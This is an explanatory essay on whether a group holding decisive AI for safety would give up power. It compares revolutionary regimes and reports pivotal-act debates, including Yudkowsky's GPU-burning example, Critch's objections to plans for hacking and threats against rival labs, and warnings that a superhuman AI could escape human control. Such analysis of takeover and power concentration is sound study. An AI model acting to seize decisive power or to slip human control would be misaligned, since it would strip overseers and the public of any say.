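# Which historical precedents fit a safety-motivated group that controls decisive AI?

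## Who might hold decisive AI for safety's sake, and what would count as entrenchment?

Decisive AI is AI that gives whoever controls it enough advantage to stop all rival AI projects or to overrule other institutions. Nobody has it yet, but researchers who fear that a badly built AI could kill or disempower humanity have argued for years about what a careful group should do if it gets decisive AI first. One answer is that the group should stop all rival projects. A custodian is a lab, a coalition of labs, a state project or an international body that controls decisive AI and says it does so for safety.

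Decisive AI has no precedent, so people tend to argue from other holders of power when predicting whether a custodian would give it up once the danger had passed. Pessimists cite revolutionary parties and military juntas, while optimists cite central banks. Other examples include states with nuclear weapons, scientists who tried to govern what they had built, and governments that ran territories in trust for other peoples. These precedents lead to different conclusions, and there is no neutral rule for choosing among them (the reference class problem). The answer therefore depends largely on how closely each one resembles a custodian and on what counts as failing to give up power.

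### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

The argument for stopping everyone else comes mostly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California. Yudkowsky was one of the first people to write about AI as a threat to human survival. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) argues that time is limited because the graphics chips (GPUs) that AI runs on are everywhere, and researchers keep improving their methods and publishing them. Yudkowsky supposes that two years after the leading group can build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with human breadth or better) capable of destroying the world, five more groups will be able to do the same, and weaker ones will follow. If every large company held back together, they would only delay the danger, unless progress in chips and software stopped worldwide. It also wouldn't help for a careful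 lab to build something weak and harmless, which Yudkowsky compares to building a sponge, because that would not stop a careless competitor six months later.

So on this view, the first group or groups with AGI must use it for a pivotal act, one very large action that prevents anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky's usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world. He says he does not advocate this, and offers it as a slight overestimate of how much power is needed. He also argues that no weak and plainly safe action could keep everyone else from building AGI, because if one existed, people could take it now without waiting for AI.

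The term also has a wider meaning. Arbital's *Pivotal act*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, defines it as an action that makes a large positive difference a billion years later, and notes that by late 2021 researchers used it for good events that decisively settle a win or make one far more likely. The definition is deliberately strict because people who want funding have an incentive to call their own work pivotal. Curing cancer or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, would not qualify, because the problem of aligning AI would remain unsolved. A unified world government that closely monitors dangerous technologies is a borderline case. For custodians, the relevant sense is the narrower one, in which a single group uses AI to take one drastic action that ends the danger from other AI projects.

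Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher in Berkeley, objects to planning a forcible shutdown of every other AGI project as much as to carrying it out. *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (Critch, 2022) describes an institution that plans to do this through hacking, tiny robots that wreck hardware, automated media campaigns and threats. It would have to hire people who can live with an adversarial stance toward the rest of the world. Neighbouring institutions would stop trusting these staff, who would also stop trusting each other, since any recruit who sounded too much like an outsider might defect from the plan. Staff who left would tell other labs about the plan, and people there would fear for their property and even their physical safety, and would race harder. If the team did get its powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves. Most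 of this harm would occur even if the institution never carried out its plan.

Critch accepts that AGI is dangerous and that, if other projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI eventually. He denies that the first lab to build AGI must therefore stop the others. He argues that a lab will probably develop other startling capabilities on its way to AGI, and that it can show these to influential outsiders who did not believe in them before and can then help to regulate. He does want humanity to have devices that could disable runaway AI hardware in an emergency, but he rejects the idea that AI developers should be the ones planning to build them.

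*Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, a sequel by Critch (2022), calls the alternative to a pivotal act a pivotal process, in which many groups act to reach the same result. For example, several states and companies could each help make the internet far more secure and build part of a network of emitters whose electromagnetic pulses would shut down any equipment that seemed to be running a rogue AI. If one institution imposed the same system on the world, that would be a pivotal act. Critch concedes that the coordination is very hard and may fail, but thinks a pivotal process is safer, and also easier because it alarms people less. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Pivotal acts means something specific* argues for dropping the term "pivotal act" altogether because it nudges people toward heroic actions, which are mostly not how anyone makes a complex system safer.

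Yudkowsky was not persuaded by the sequel. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what they would do to countries that refused. He added that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank that such things are scary, and that Critch's version sounded milder only because it was vague. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, doubted that regulation would work. He pointed out that the world has not banned gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, despite alarming demonstrations and many ideas for regulating it. He thought a single group was orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, even after allowing for everybody's hostile reactions. Critch replied that nobody can judge the act separately from the intentions that must come before it.

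This disagreement depends largely on whether governments will act on a clear demonstration in the time available, and in 2022 neither side had much evidence. But on the question of who would give up power, the two proposals are more similar than the dispute makes them seem. Burning the chips once would achieve little, because factories would make more. The group would have to keep preventing their use, quite possibly against governments that now regarded it as an enemy. A pivotal process would also leave somebody running the monitors and the off switch. Either proposal would create a lasting power to stop AI projects, and the process would differ mainly in sharing that power more widely.

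Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that a group's sincerity about safety makes little difference to how we should expect the world to respond when it gathers power. He uses "structural power-seeking" for any actions that tend to leave an actor with a lot of power, whatever the actor wants it for. People gathering power for the right reasons find it very hard to show this credibly, he argues, because people with the wrong reasons would say the same things, so society's defences against power-seekers apply to both. His example was MIRI, which was interested in pivotal acts. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, disputed the example because he thought MIRI was designing an institution with highly conditional power that other people would wield. Another objection was that blocking AI projects falls far short of replacing governments.

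Both objections may well be right about MIRI. They don't undermine the main point, because it concerns what an outsider can verify, and because a plan for power still requires someone to hold that power. A custodian's evident sincerity is therefore weak evidence that it will give up power, and a useful test has to rely on things outsiders can see.

### Four possible custodians

Yudkowsky and Critch mostly had a single lab in mind as the custodian. Its power would begin as private property, in the form of models, chips and know-how that it made or bought. Its directors could replace its managers, at least on paper. Its home government could take over the whole enterprise, so a lab can act as custodian only if that government agrees, fails to notice or can no longer prevent it.

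A state-run project would start with legal authority and armed force, which a lab lacks. If the state is a democracy, it also has the advantage that voters can remove the people in charge. But the project would probably be secret, so voters would know little about it, and the AI might help an incumbent stay in office without voters' support (the worry behind recent writing on AI-enabled coups). Rival states would treat the project as a threat as soon as they learned of it.

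Labs in a coalition could monitor one another, and each would keep some ability to leave, which protects the members. Protection for outsiders depends on whether the labs compete with one another or unite against them, because companies that jointly decide who may build advanced AI have an interest in keeping newcomers out.

An international body would hold power that states had delegated to it by treaty, and those states could in principle vote out its officers or withdraw. Of the four, it has the clearest source of authority but the least force of its own. To halt a project inside a great power, it would need chips, intelligence and probably soldiers from its members, and whichever member supplied them might be the real custodian.

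Control can pass from one of these forms to another. A government might nationalise a lab in a crisis, or a coalition might hand its models to a treaty body. The first holder's promises may not bind the next.

### Four measures of entrenchment

Entrenchment means holding power beyond what the holders promised or what their purpose justified. It has four measures:

- Overstay: the holders keep power after the stated end date or condition has passed.
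- Removability: whether anyone outside the group can replace it or take the power away, both lawfully and in practice. A right that nobody could exercise does not count for much.
- Self-succession: the holders, or people they choose, stay in charge when a term or a lifetime ends.
- Remit growth: the power spreads to matters beyond those for which the holders first got it.

A group can be entrenched by some of these measures and not by others. For example, a port town in a plague year might let five doctors turn away any ship for the next two years. Ten years later, the doctors are still turning ships away, and whenever one dies, the other four choose a successor. But they have never controlled anything except ships, and the town council can dismiss them by an ordinary vote. It once dismissed one, who left without resisting. The doctors are entrenched by overstay and self-succession, but not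 by the other two measures. If they had instead spent their two years taking over the town's courts and taxes, beyond the reach of any vote, and then left on the agreed day, they would have been entrenched by those other two measures but not by overstay or self-succession.

The doctors may have done good work, and the town may have stayed healthy and grown rich, but the doctors still overstayed. Entrenchment is different from misrule. A group can govern well after its mandate ends, and rulers can do great damage even if they leave on time. A custodian's defenders could fairly reply that some overstay would be welcome if the danger had not passed, and they might be right. But the custodian would have the best information about the danger and the most to lose by declaring it over, and the four measures help to show whether anyone else gets a say.

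### Eight features for comparing precedents

A precedent is informative to the extent that it resembles a custodian in the features that plausibly affect whether people give up power. Eight of these features seem worth checking.

1. How the holders got the power. They may have seized it, received it by delegation or built it. Whoever delegates a power usually keeps some way to recall it, while a group that built its own has no one to return it to.
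2. Emergency or standing task. An emergency is supposed to end. Stopping dangerous AI looks like an emergency at the outset, but if Yudkowsky is right that ever weaker groups become able to build it, the job has no natural last day.
3. A stated end date or condition. Anyone can check a date. A condition such as "when AI is safe" needs a judge, and the judge may be the holder.
4. Who can remove the holders, and whether those people have the information and the practical means to do it.
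5. How much cooperation the holders need from others. Someone who depends on soldiers, taxpayers, suppliers or staff has to keep bargaining with them.
6. Organised enemies at the start. Enemies give a group a reason to arm itself, and a reason to fear what will happen after it steps down. Critch's complaint about pivotal act intentions is partly that they create enemies in advance.
7. Cohesion and ideology. A close-knit group with a strong sense of mission finds it easier to act together, and easier to believe that its successors would ruin the work.
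8. Narrow power or general rule. A body that sets one interest rate has less to abuse than a government has.

The eighth feature is especially awkward for AI. Arbital describes the search for a pivotal act as a search for a limited task, one where an AI that does it and not certain other things would be much safer to build. Yudkowsky doubts that capabilities divide so neatly, arguing that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones. By the same reasoning, an AI that could find and disable every rival project could do many other things for its owner. A custodian with a narrow mandate might therefore still control an AI with broad capabilities.

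### Where the developers stand in December 2026

No AI developer holds decisive AI in this sense, and none has announced a plan to seize power. Several companies have models of similar strength, and none can make the others stop. In 2022 Critch was relieved that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did not seem to espouse pivotal acts, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since published statements that suggest the same. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, denies that the company's strategy is to rush to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the aim as a "Race to the Top", in which a responsible company sets an example and the market for talent and customers pushes its rivals to copy it. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed on November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg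 Brockman count competition among the things that help prevent a concentration of power.

The developers are clear cases on the first feature, since they built what they have with investors' money and nobody delegated it to them. The second is less settled, because selling products is a standing business but their leaders increasingly write as if in an emergency. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the September essay that came before Part 2, Amodei (2026) called on companies to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Earlier, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he had likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello. The worry that institutions move too slowly is fair, but a future custodian could also use it to explain why it had not waited for anyone's permission.

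Neither company has decisive AI, and neither has set an end date for holding it, but both have described conditions. Altman and Brockman want the leading labs to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that labs would need safeguards in place before each step up. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques and human capabilities grow. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Conditions based on confidence or belief need someone to judge whether they have been met, and in Amodei's case that is the company itself. OpenAI's 2018 charter comes closer to the custodian's situation. It commits OpenAI to stop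 competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first and to start assisting it, which covers the case in which somebody else is ahead.

The two companies' most unusual arrangements concern who can remove the holders. Under the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025, a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which is a public benefit corporation (a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit). The foundation appoints the directors of the business and can dismiss them. At the outset, however, nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the foundation was hardly outside the group. OpenAI's earlier nonprofit board used its power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Within five days Altman was back, and three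 of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him were on their way out. The board had the legal power to dismiss a chief executive but could not make the dismissal last, at least against one whom both the staff and the largest investor wanted.

Anthropic relies on a Long-Term Benefit Trust, set up in 2023, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company. A special class of stock lets them elect a growing share of its board, up to a majority. They also elect their own successors, a small case of self-succession meant to keep investors from choosing the trustees. Anthropic says that, as a failsafe, a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Zach Stein-Perlman argued in 2024 that the trust might be powerless in practice because of this, and complained that the company had not published the details that would settle the matter.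 The failsafe makes the trustees removable in a sense, but the people who could override them are investors, whose interests the trust exists to balance. The general public has no vote among the trustees or the stockholders.

Both companies gave outside evaluators access in the autumn of 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, now have access much like an employee's. The company cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). These assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Such access helps with one half of removability, because people who might want to replace a company's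 leaders first need to know what those leaders are doing. But it gives the evaluators no power to replace anyone, and Amodei describes Anthropic's commitment as voluntary and unilateral.

The US government has so far asked AI companies for voluntary commitments. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the rest. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, a small first step toward a coalition. The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding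 and said that AI firms should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms similarly. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, December 2026) reports that the White House announced on December 3 that the six companies had agreed to have their internal teams and external auditors in place by the end of the month.

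The accord also bears on the old disagreement between Critch and Wentworth. Its language about models that break into computer systems came after three signatories had disclosed incidents of roughly that kind. As Critch had hoped, alarming demonstrations did get outsiders involved, but the result was a voluntary agreement, which is closer to what Wentworth would have predicted. Amodei now wants more than a voluntary agreement. The proposed legislation outlined in Part 2 would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. It would let the government block risky training, and it would impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Such a law would give someone outside the companies the legal power to stop them.

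On the remaining features, today's developers look much weaker than a custodian would. They need chips from suppliers, money from investors, customers, electricity and the tolerance of governments. The 2023 staff revolt showed how much OpenAI needed its employees, although that dependence may be shrinking, since Amodei notes that AI models already write most of the code at the major AI companies. The developers' enemies are mostly commercial rivals. Hostility between states is sharper. Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not be allowed to build powerful AI first, though he welcomes an incident hotline between the United States and China.

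Cohesion and ideology vary between companies. Anthropic has a strong sense of mission, and Amodei writes that many recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He also acknowledges that the Race to the Top works better for a company that is in the lead, but that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. This is an example of the problem Ngo describes, since a company will try to be ahead whether it wants the lead for safety or for profit. Karpf (2026), writing from outside the company in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei proposes to slow the race while he runs the company that is winning it and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf is willing to assume that Amodei's concern is genuine, and concludes that society should stop entrusting him with so much power.

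On whether their power is narrow or amounts to general rule, the developers govern nobody, but they are building AI that is as general as they can make it. Altman and Brockman warn that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. In that case, the people who nominally held decisive AI could not hand it back even if they wanted to.

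## Why is there no neutral way to choose a reference class?

A forecaster who wants to know what a custodian will do can take the inside view and study the group's own charter, leaders and promises. Or the forecaster can take the outside view and ask how often other groups in a similar position gave up power. Those similar cases make up a reference class, and the share of them that had a given outcome is the base rate. The outside view has a good reputation among forecasters, which is partly why people who argue about AI reach for juntas and central banks. But that reputation comes from forecasts about school essays, curricula and railways, where it is much easier to tell which cases are similar.

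### A curriculum that took eight years

*Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) illustrates the outside view with the best-known story about it, which comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He belonged to a team of academics and teachers writing a curriculum for a new subject in Israeli high schools. Everyone on the team wrote down how many months the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30. Someone then asked one member, an expert on curricula, how long similar teams had needed from the same stage. He answered that about 40% of them had never finished, and that he couldn't recall any that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum.

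The expert knew all of this before he wrote down his own estimate. Collins's *The outside view* describes the planning fallacy as people's tendency to underestimate the time and cost of difficult tasks, even when they know that most similar tasks ran late or over budget. In a smaller example from LessWrong's *Outside View*, Japanese students expected, on average, to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. When asked about similar work in the past, they said they had usually finished one day before the deadline then too.

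Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of very large projects, turned the idea into a procedure. Planners collect finished projects of the same type, work out how far the final costs exceeded the estimates, and raise the new estimate to match. According to Flyvbjerg's data on railways, planners should add 40% to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, or 68% to cut the chance of an overrun to one in ten. Britain made the procedure compulsory for new government transport projects, and Denmark soon followed.

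Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Reference class forecasting*, reviewed 61 studies of this procedure. The results are mostly favourable, and include more accurate cost forecasts for 420 public buildings in Turkey. But Iceland's road planners had little reason to switch because their forecasts were already good, and a long study of one very large Danish project found no improvement. Another study found that the procedure beat two standard forecasting techniques only when the new project was similar enough to the projects in the class.

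### One case belongs to many classes

The curriculum expert had little difficulty deciding what counted as a similar team. The choice is often harder. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), which recommends the method, calls the choice "both art and science".

Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a sixty-year-old woman who smokes and swims a mile every morning will die within ten years. Sixty-year-old smokers and sixty-year-old daily swimmers die at different rates, and the insurer may have no figures for people who do both. It could keep adding details, such as her town, her job, and her grandparents' ages at death, but each one shrinks the reference class until she is the only person left in it. The death rate in that class will be either 0% or 100%, and the insurer can't know which in advance.

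Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who thought of probabilities as frequencies, proposed using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This advice is sensible but often fails to give a single answer. There may be reliable statistics for both the smokers and the swimmers, and neither class contains the other. The rule also doesn't specify how many cases make statistics reliable.

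Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that the problem affects the other main views of probability as well as Reichenbach's. The clearest way to avoid it is to treat a probability as somebody's degree of belief and allow any consistent set of beliefs, but then probability gives no guidance about what to believe. Once we require beliefs to respect the evidence of frequencies, we have to decide which frequencies. Hájek suggests that the basic facts are conditional probabilities, such as the probability of death given that someone smokes or given that she swims. The mathematics relates these numbers to one another but doesn't determine which one applies to a particular person. *Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) also locates the difficulty in deciding which objective considerations should constrain a person's beliefs,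 whatever we take probability to be.

An insurer with a million customers can try many ways of grouping them, check each against later deaths, and keep whichever predicts best. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem efficiently when someone makes many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. A forecast about the first custodian is an individual case, and there may never be another case to check the grouping against.

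The choice of grouping affects the forecast even in Flyvbjerg's own field. *Reference Class Forecasting Depends on How You Define "Similar"*, a May 2026 post on a website for project managers, describes its author's study of US mass transit projects. Planners usually group such projects under administrative headings such as "light rail" and "metro". The author instead used a clustering program to group them by physical features (length of track, number of stations, share of the line underground, and trains), without giving it data on costs or delays. The new groups had different spreads of costs and delays from the old ones, so the amount a planner needed to add to the budget would have depended on the grouping. The post gives no figures for the size of these differences. Its author still supports reference class forecasting and wants planners to justify their groupings and test others.

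Requiring closer similarity also leaves fewer cases to compare. In a study of 52 projects that Cantarelli and colleagues discuss, forecasts became more accurate as the researchers matched projects on more properties, but less reliable because fewer projects were left in each class. Sometimes there are no close matches at all. No one has built a commercial fusion power plant, so a team that wanted to estimate the cost of one argued for using other kinds of projects that were equally new and complex. Decisive AI poses the same difficulty. The narrowest class, groups that have controlled decisive AI, is empty, while the broadest, groups that have held power over others, includes nearly every government. We need a view about which similarities matter to choose a useful class between these extremes.

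### Reference class tennis

Yudkowsky, whose case for pivotal acts relies on a detailed account of how AI will develop, has long objected to how people use the outside view in arguments about AI. One of his complaints is that people use it to end conversations. They assign AI to a class, declare that the outside view beats the inside view, and then dismiss every reason AI might be different as more inside view. In his dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato uses this tactic to argue that souls exist after death. His companion objects that Kahneman compared things almost as alike as flips of the same coin, while Plato is comparing wholly different processes. Plato replies that pointing out such differences is the mistake the outside view corrects.

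When both sides do this, the result is "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with its own favourite and neither can settle the argument. If one person says that custodians will behave like the Bolsheviks, the other can reply that they will behave like central bankers. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, has argued that there is nothing special about the outside view. Choosing past projects with a similar budget, staff and incentives is ordinary induction, and how well it works depends on which features someone chose to match.

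Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, advised people in 2021 to stop using the term "outside view". He had noticed that people now used it for extrapolating trends, deferring to experts, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class, but all of them benefited from the prestige that reference classes had gained from research. He did not object to reference classes and wanted people to name the method they were using. Others thought this went too far. Michael Aird suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", which would at least remind people that there are several.

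In reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky proposed a test. If the new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, the argument is an analogy and shouldn't be given the authority of reference class forecasting. In the research that made the method famous, people predicted this year's Christmas shopping from past years' shopping. One objection is that even this prediction requires judging that the coming year will resemble the earlier ones, so the difference is one of degree. I agree that no sharp line separates analogy from reference class forecasting, but custodians are far toward the analogy end, because two military juntas have much more in common with each other than either has with a company that owns a very capable AI.

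Defenders of the method have a good answer to part of this. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found that the best forecasters usually start from a base rate and then adjust it. People who run a project nearly always believe that theirs is different, which Flyvbjerg calls uniqueness bias. A custodian would have a motive to make the same claim, and could support it by truthfully saying that no junta ever faced a danger like AI. Flyvbjerg argues that the outside view helps most with projects that the people in charge have never attempted before. But he means projects that are new to a particular place or organisation, such as a town's first stadium, which can be compared with stadiums that other towns have built.

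### Six classes and two averages

The closest precedent in method for comparing custodians with past holders of power is an exercise from 2023 by the economist Zach Freitas-Groff. Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected reference classes for two outcomes: that superhuman AI causes human extinction, and that it takes control of the resources people now have. There were six classes:

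- the arrival of a much more intelligent species
- other threats that might cause human extinction
- governments and corporations, which are in some ways more capable than any individual
- earlier inventions
- AI systems so far
- defective products

For each one he listed reasons to trust it and reasons not to.

Freitas-Groff's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he interpreted and combined the reference classes. His estimate for AI control of human resources ranged from 5% to 60%. He offers these numbers as priors, or starting points to adjust in light of more specific arguments.

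Some of the spread comes from choices within a single class. The same fossils can give very different estimates of how dangerous a newly intelligent arrival is to everyone else, depending on which newcomers are counted. About 67% of the genera (groups of related species) of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. Humans are one of four genera of great apes, and Freitas-Groff knew of no extinctions that the others had caused, so counting all great apes lowers the figure to about 17%. Counting all 72 genera of primates lowers it to below 1%.

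The method of averaging also made a large difference. Over fifty years, the weighted arithmetic mean of the extinction estimates was about 4%, while the geometric mean, which gives very small numbers more influence, was about 0.03%. The two averages for control of resources were much closer, at about 16% and 26%. Averages differ most when some estimates are tiny, which is mildly encouraging for forecasts about entrenchment. Overstaying and leaving have both been common among rulers, so the base rates are unlikely to differ by a factor of a thousand.

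Freitas-Groff finds the tennis objection informative but not very damaging. He replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the spread of results still indicates a reasonable range. He adds that the exercise shows which classes a person has to rely on to reach a high or low number. In his results, for example, the more weight people put on what humans did to other animals, the more they should worry about AI. This is the most persuasive of his three replies, because it holds even if people never agree on which classes to use. The claim about plausibility is weaker, since plausibility is what they disagree about. Freitas-Groff weighted the classes by his own judgement, calls the work rough, and asks readers not to treat it as the final word.

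Freitas-Groff acknowledges that his figures for control also combine different kinds of quantity. Some are shares, such as government spending as a fraction of the economy, and others are probabilities, such as the chance that a major invention transforms society. This is a reason to decide what we are measuring before we collect any cases for custodians.

### Choosing cases before seeing the answer

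Suppose a general promises elections within two years, holds them on time, and wins them after banning the main opposition party. This is self-succession but not overstay, because the general met the deadline. Someone who decides which of these outcomes to count after reading about the general can classify the case either way, but someone who decides beforehand can't.

Cases should be chosen by how they began and what constrained them, not by how they ended. The class "revolutionaries who became dictators" is useless for predicting whether revolutionaries become dictators. Less obvious versions of this mistake are common because people remember Lenin more readily than the committees that dissolved themselves on schedule. Cantarelli and colleagues report advice to start with a large pool of cases and select from it by stated criteria, which guards against samples that are too small or too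 favorable. The transit study applied the same principle by leaving costs and delays out of the data given to its clustering program.

If we think people give up power mainly because someone can make them, we should group cases by who could remove the holders, but if we think ideology matters more, we should group them by ideology. Choosing a reference class therefore requires a theory of why people give up power, and that theory is part of the inside view that reference classes were supposed to replace. The eight features for comparing a precedent with a custodian are such a theory. Stating them in advance doesn't make them neutral, but it lets a critic dispute a particular feature instead of offering another precedent.

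Using several reference classes is safer than using one. David Manheim, a researcher who writes on forecasting and risk, recommends taking many outside views. The post *Model Combination and Adjustment* argues that anyone who relies on one favourite class is claiming to know too much, and suggests weighting several by their relevance.

There is some experimental support for both ideas. *Robust analogizing and the outside view* (Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer, 2012) reports two tests. In the first, which concerned private-equity investors, building a whole reference class of comparable investments worked better than relying on a few familiar ones. The second involved forecasting how much money films would earn. In the McKinsey interview *How to take the ‘outside view’*, Dan Lovallo explains that the forecasts used only a film's poster and a description of one or two lines. The researchers obtained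 ratings of how similar each film was to 40 others. Their method, similarity-based forecasting, gave the most similar films the most weight, whereas ordinary reference class forecasting would count every film equally. The similarity-based method produced better forecasts than regression models, which estimate a separate effect for each measured feature.

Weighting precedents by similarity is easier with films than with political history. There are many films, their earnings are all measured in money, and forecasters soon learn the result. In political history, the people rating similarity usually know how each case ended, and those who distrust the AI's custodians may come to rate them as more like the Bolsheviks. It would help to have people with opposing views do the rating, and to fix the weights before calculating anything.

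### A small example

The numbers in this example are invented. During a flood, engineers take over a country's dams with the help of soldiers. Parliament then approves the takeover for one year. Will the engineers keep control after the year ends?

One reference class contains 20 armed seizures of public works, and the holders overstayed in 16 (80%) of them. The other contains 50 emergency commissions that parliaments appointed, and 10 (20%) of them overstayed. The engineers match a typical seizure on six of eight features and a typical commission on three (one feature fits both). Each seizure therefore gets twice the weight of each commission.

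| Method | Calculation | Chance of overstay |
|---|---|---|
| Armed seizures only | 16 ÷ 20 | 80% |
| Commissions only | 10 ÷ 50 | 20% |
| Simple average of the two rates | (80% + 20%) ÷ 2 | 50% |
| All cases pooled equally | 26 ÷ 70 | 37% |
| Rates weighted by similarity | (2 × 80% + 20%) ÷ 3 | 60% |
| Individual cases weighted by similarity | (2 × 16 + 10) ÷ (2 × 20 + 50) | 47% |

The same 70 cases give six answers. Pooling them pulls the forecast toward the commissions because there are more of them. There may be more only because parliaments keep better records than soldiers do, so weighting the two rates seems more sensible here than weighting individual cases. If a critic reverses the weights and counts the commissions double, the weighted rate drops from 60% to 40%. The two sides would then disagree by 20 percentage points, instead of the 60 that separated them when each used only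 one class.

Counting features like this assumes that each matters equally. If the soldiers' loyalty decides everything, the other seven matches matter very little. A weighted average of these two rates must also fall between 20% and 80%, whatever the weights. If the engineers had some power that no earlier group had, such as being able to run the dams without staff, the true chance could lie outside that range, and reweighting the 70 cases would not reveal it.

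## How long do revolutionary parties keep the power they seize?

The Bolsheviks seized power in Russia in November 1917, and their party held it until 1991. They are an obvious precedent for a pessimist to choose, and they belong to a group of regimes that political scientists have counted. Lachapelle, Levitsky and colleagues (2020), in *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability*, compared all the authoritarian regimes they could identify between 1900 and 2015 and found that those born of violent social revolution lasted unusually long. Two of them, Levitsky and Way (2022), report in *A Theory of Revolutionary Durability*, the opening chapter of their book *Revolution and Dictatorship*, that 71% of the revolutionary regimes survived for thirty years or more, against 19% of the others. The revolutionary regimes' annual failure rate, the chance that a regime in power at the start of a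 year loses power during it, was barely a fifth of the others'.

These figures measure how long revolutionary dictatorships last, but people often use them as if they measured how often a group that seizes power for a cause keeps it.

### Which regimes are in the count

For Levitsky and Way, a social revolution begins when a mass movement from outside the state overthrows a regime by force. The old army and police collapse, and the new rulers start to remake society, for example by seizing land or suppressing a religion. This definition excludes military coups and transformations that officials impose from above, as Kemal Atatürk did in Turkey.

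The researchers started with an existing list of 355 autocracies and kept those whose rulers had come to power irregularly, had come from outside the state, and had tried to transform society. The list omits governments that fell before the end of their first calendar year, so the researchers also checked 219 autocratic leaders who had lasted less than a year, and added two revolutionary governments, in Finland (1918) and Hungary (1919). The usual summary, "20 of 355", is slightly wrong because only 18 of the 20 revolutionary regimes come from the list.

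Five of the 18 regimes fell within thirty years: Bolivia, Cambodia, Guinea-Bissau, Nicaragua and the first Taliban government in Afghanistan. Those in Rwanda and Eritrea had not yet lasted thirty years when the data ended in 2015, but both have now. A plain count therefore gives 13 survivors out of 18, or 72%, very close to the published headline figure of 71%. Including Finland and Hungary lowers it to 13 out of 20, or 65%.

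Revolutionary autocracies still fail less often than other autocracies under most of the checks that Lachapelle and colleagues ran. When their supplementary material adjusts for income, economic growth, population and oil, revolutionary regimes fail at about a quarter of the rate of the others. When they also adjust for whether a party, an army, a monarch or a single strongman rules, revolutionary regimes fail at about 40% of the others' rate. They label this last adjustment "post-treatment". A revolution may itself create a strong ruling party, so comparing only regimes with such parties leaves out part of the revolution's effect.

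The result also depends somewhat on a few very long-lived regimes. When the analysis adjusts for type of rule, the difference is no longer statistically significant at the 5% level if Mexico, the Soviet Union, China and Vietnam are left out. Without that adjustment, it remains significant even when the six longest-lived regimes are dropped. A 2021 erratum to *Social Revolution and Authoritarian Durability* corrects only the dataset's identification number.

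The adjustment for type of rule matters for custodians because a lab could be a disciplined organisation without having had a revolution. Levitsky and Way find that, among autocracies run by parties, revolutionary regimes are a little less than half as likely as the others to collapse in a given year. So some of the staying power that people attribute to revolution is common to ruling parties in general.

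*Revolutions and lasting change* (The World, 2020) puts the average life of a revolutionary autocracy at nearly 40 years and that of other autocracies at 15. Even the lower average isn't reassuring. A group that promised to leave after two years and stayed for 15 would have overstayed by 13 years, though this research would count it as a short-lived regime.

### The regimes that are still standing

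Nine of the twenty regimes were still in power when the book came out, and all nine appear to remain in power in December 2026: Algeria, Angola, China, Cuba, Eritrea, Iran, Mozambique, Rwanda and Vietnam.

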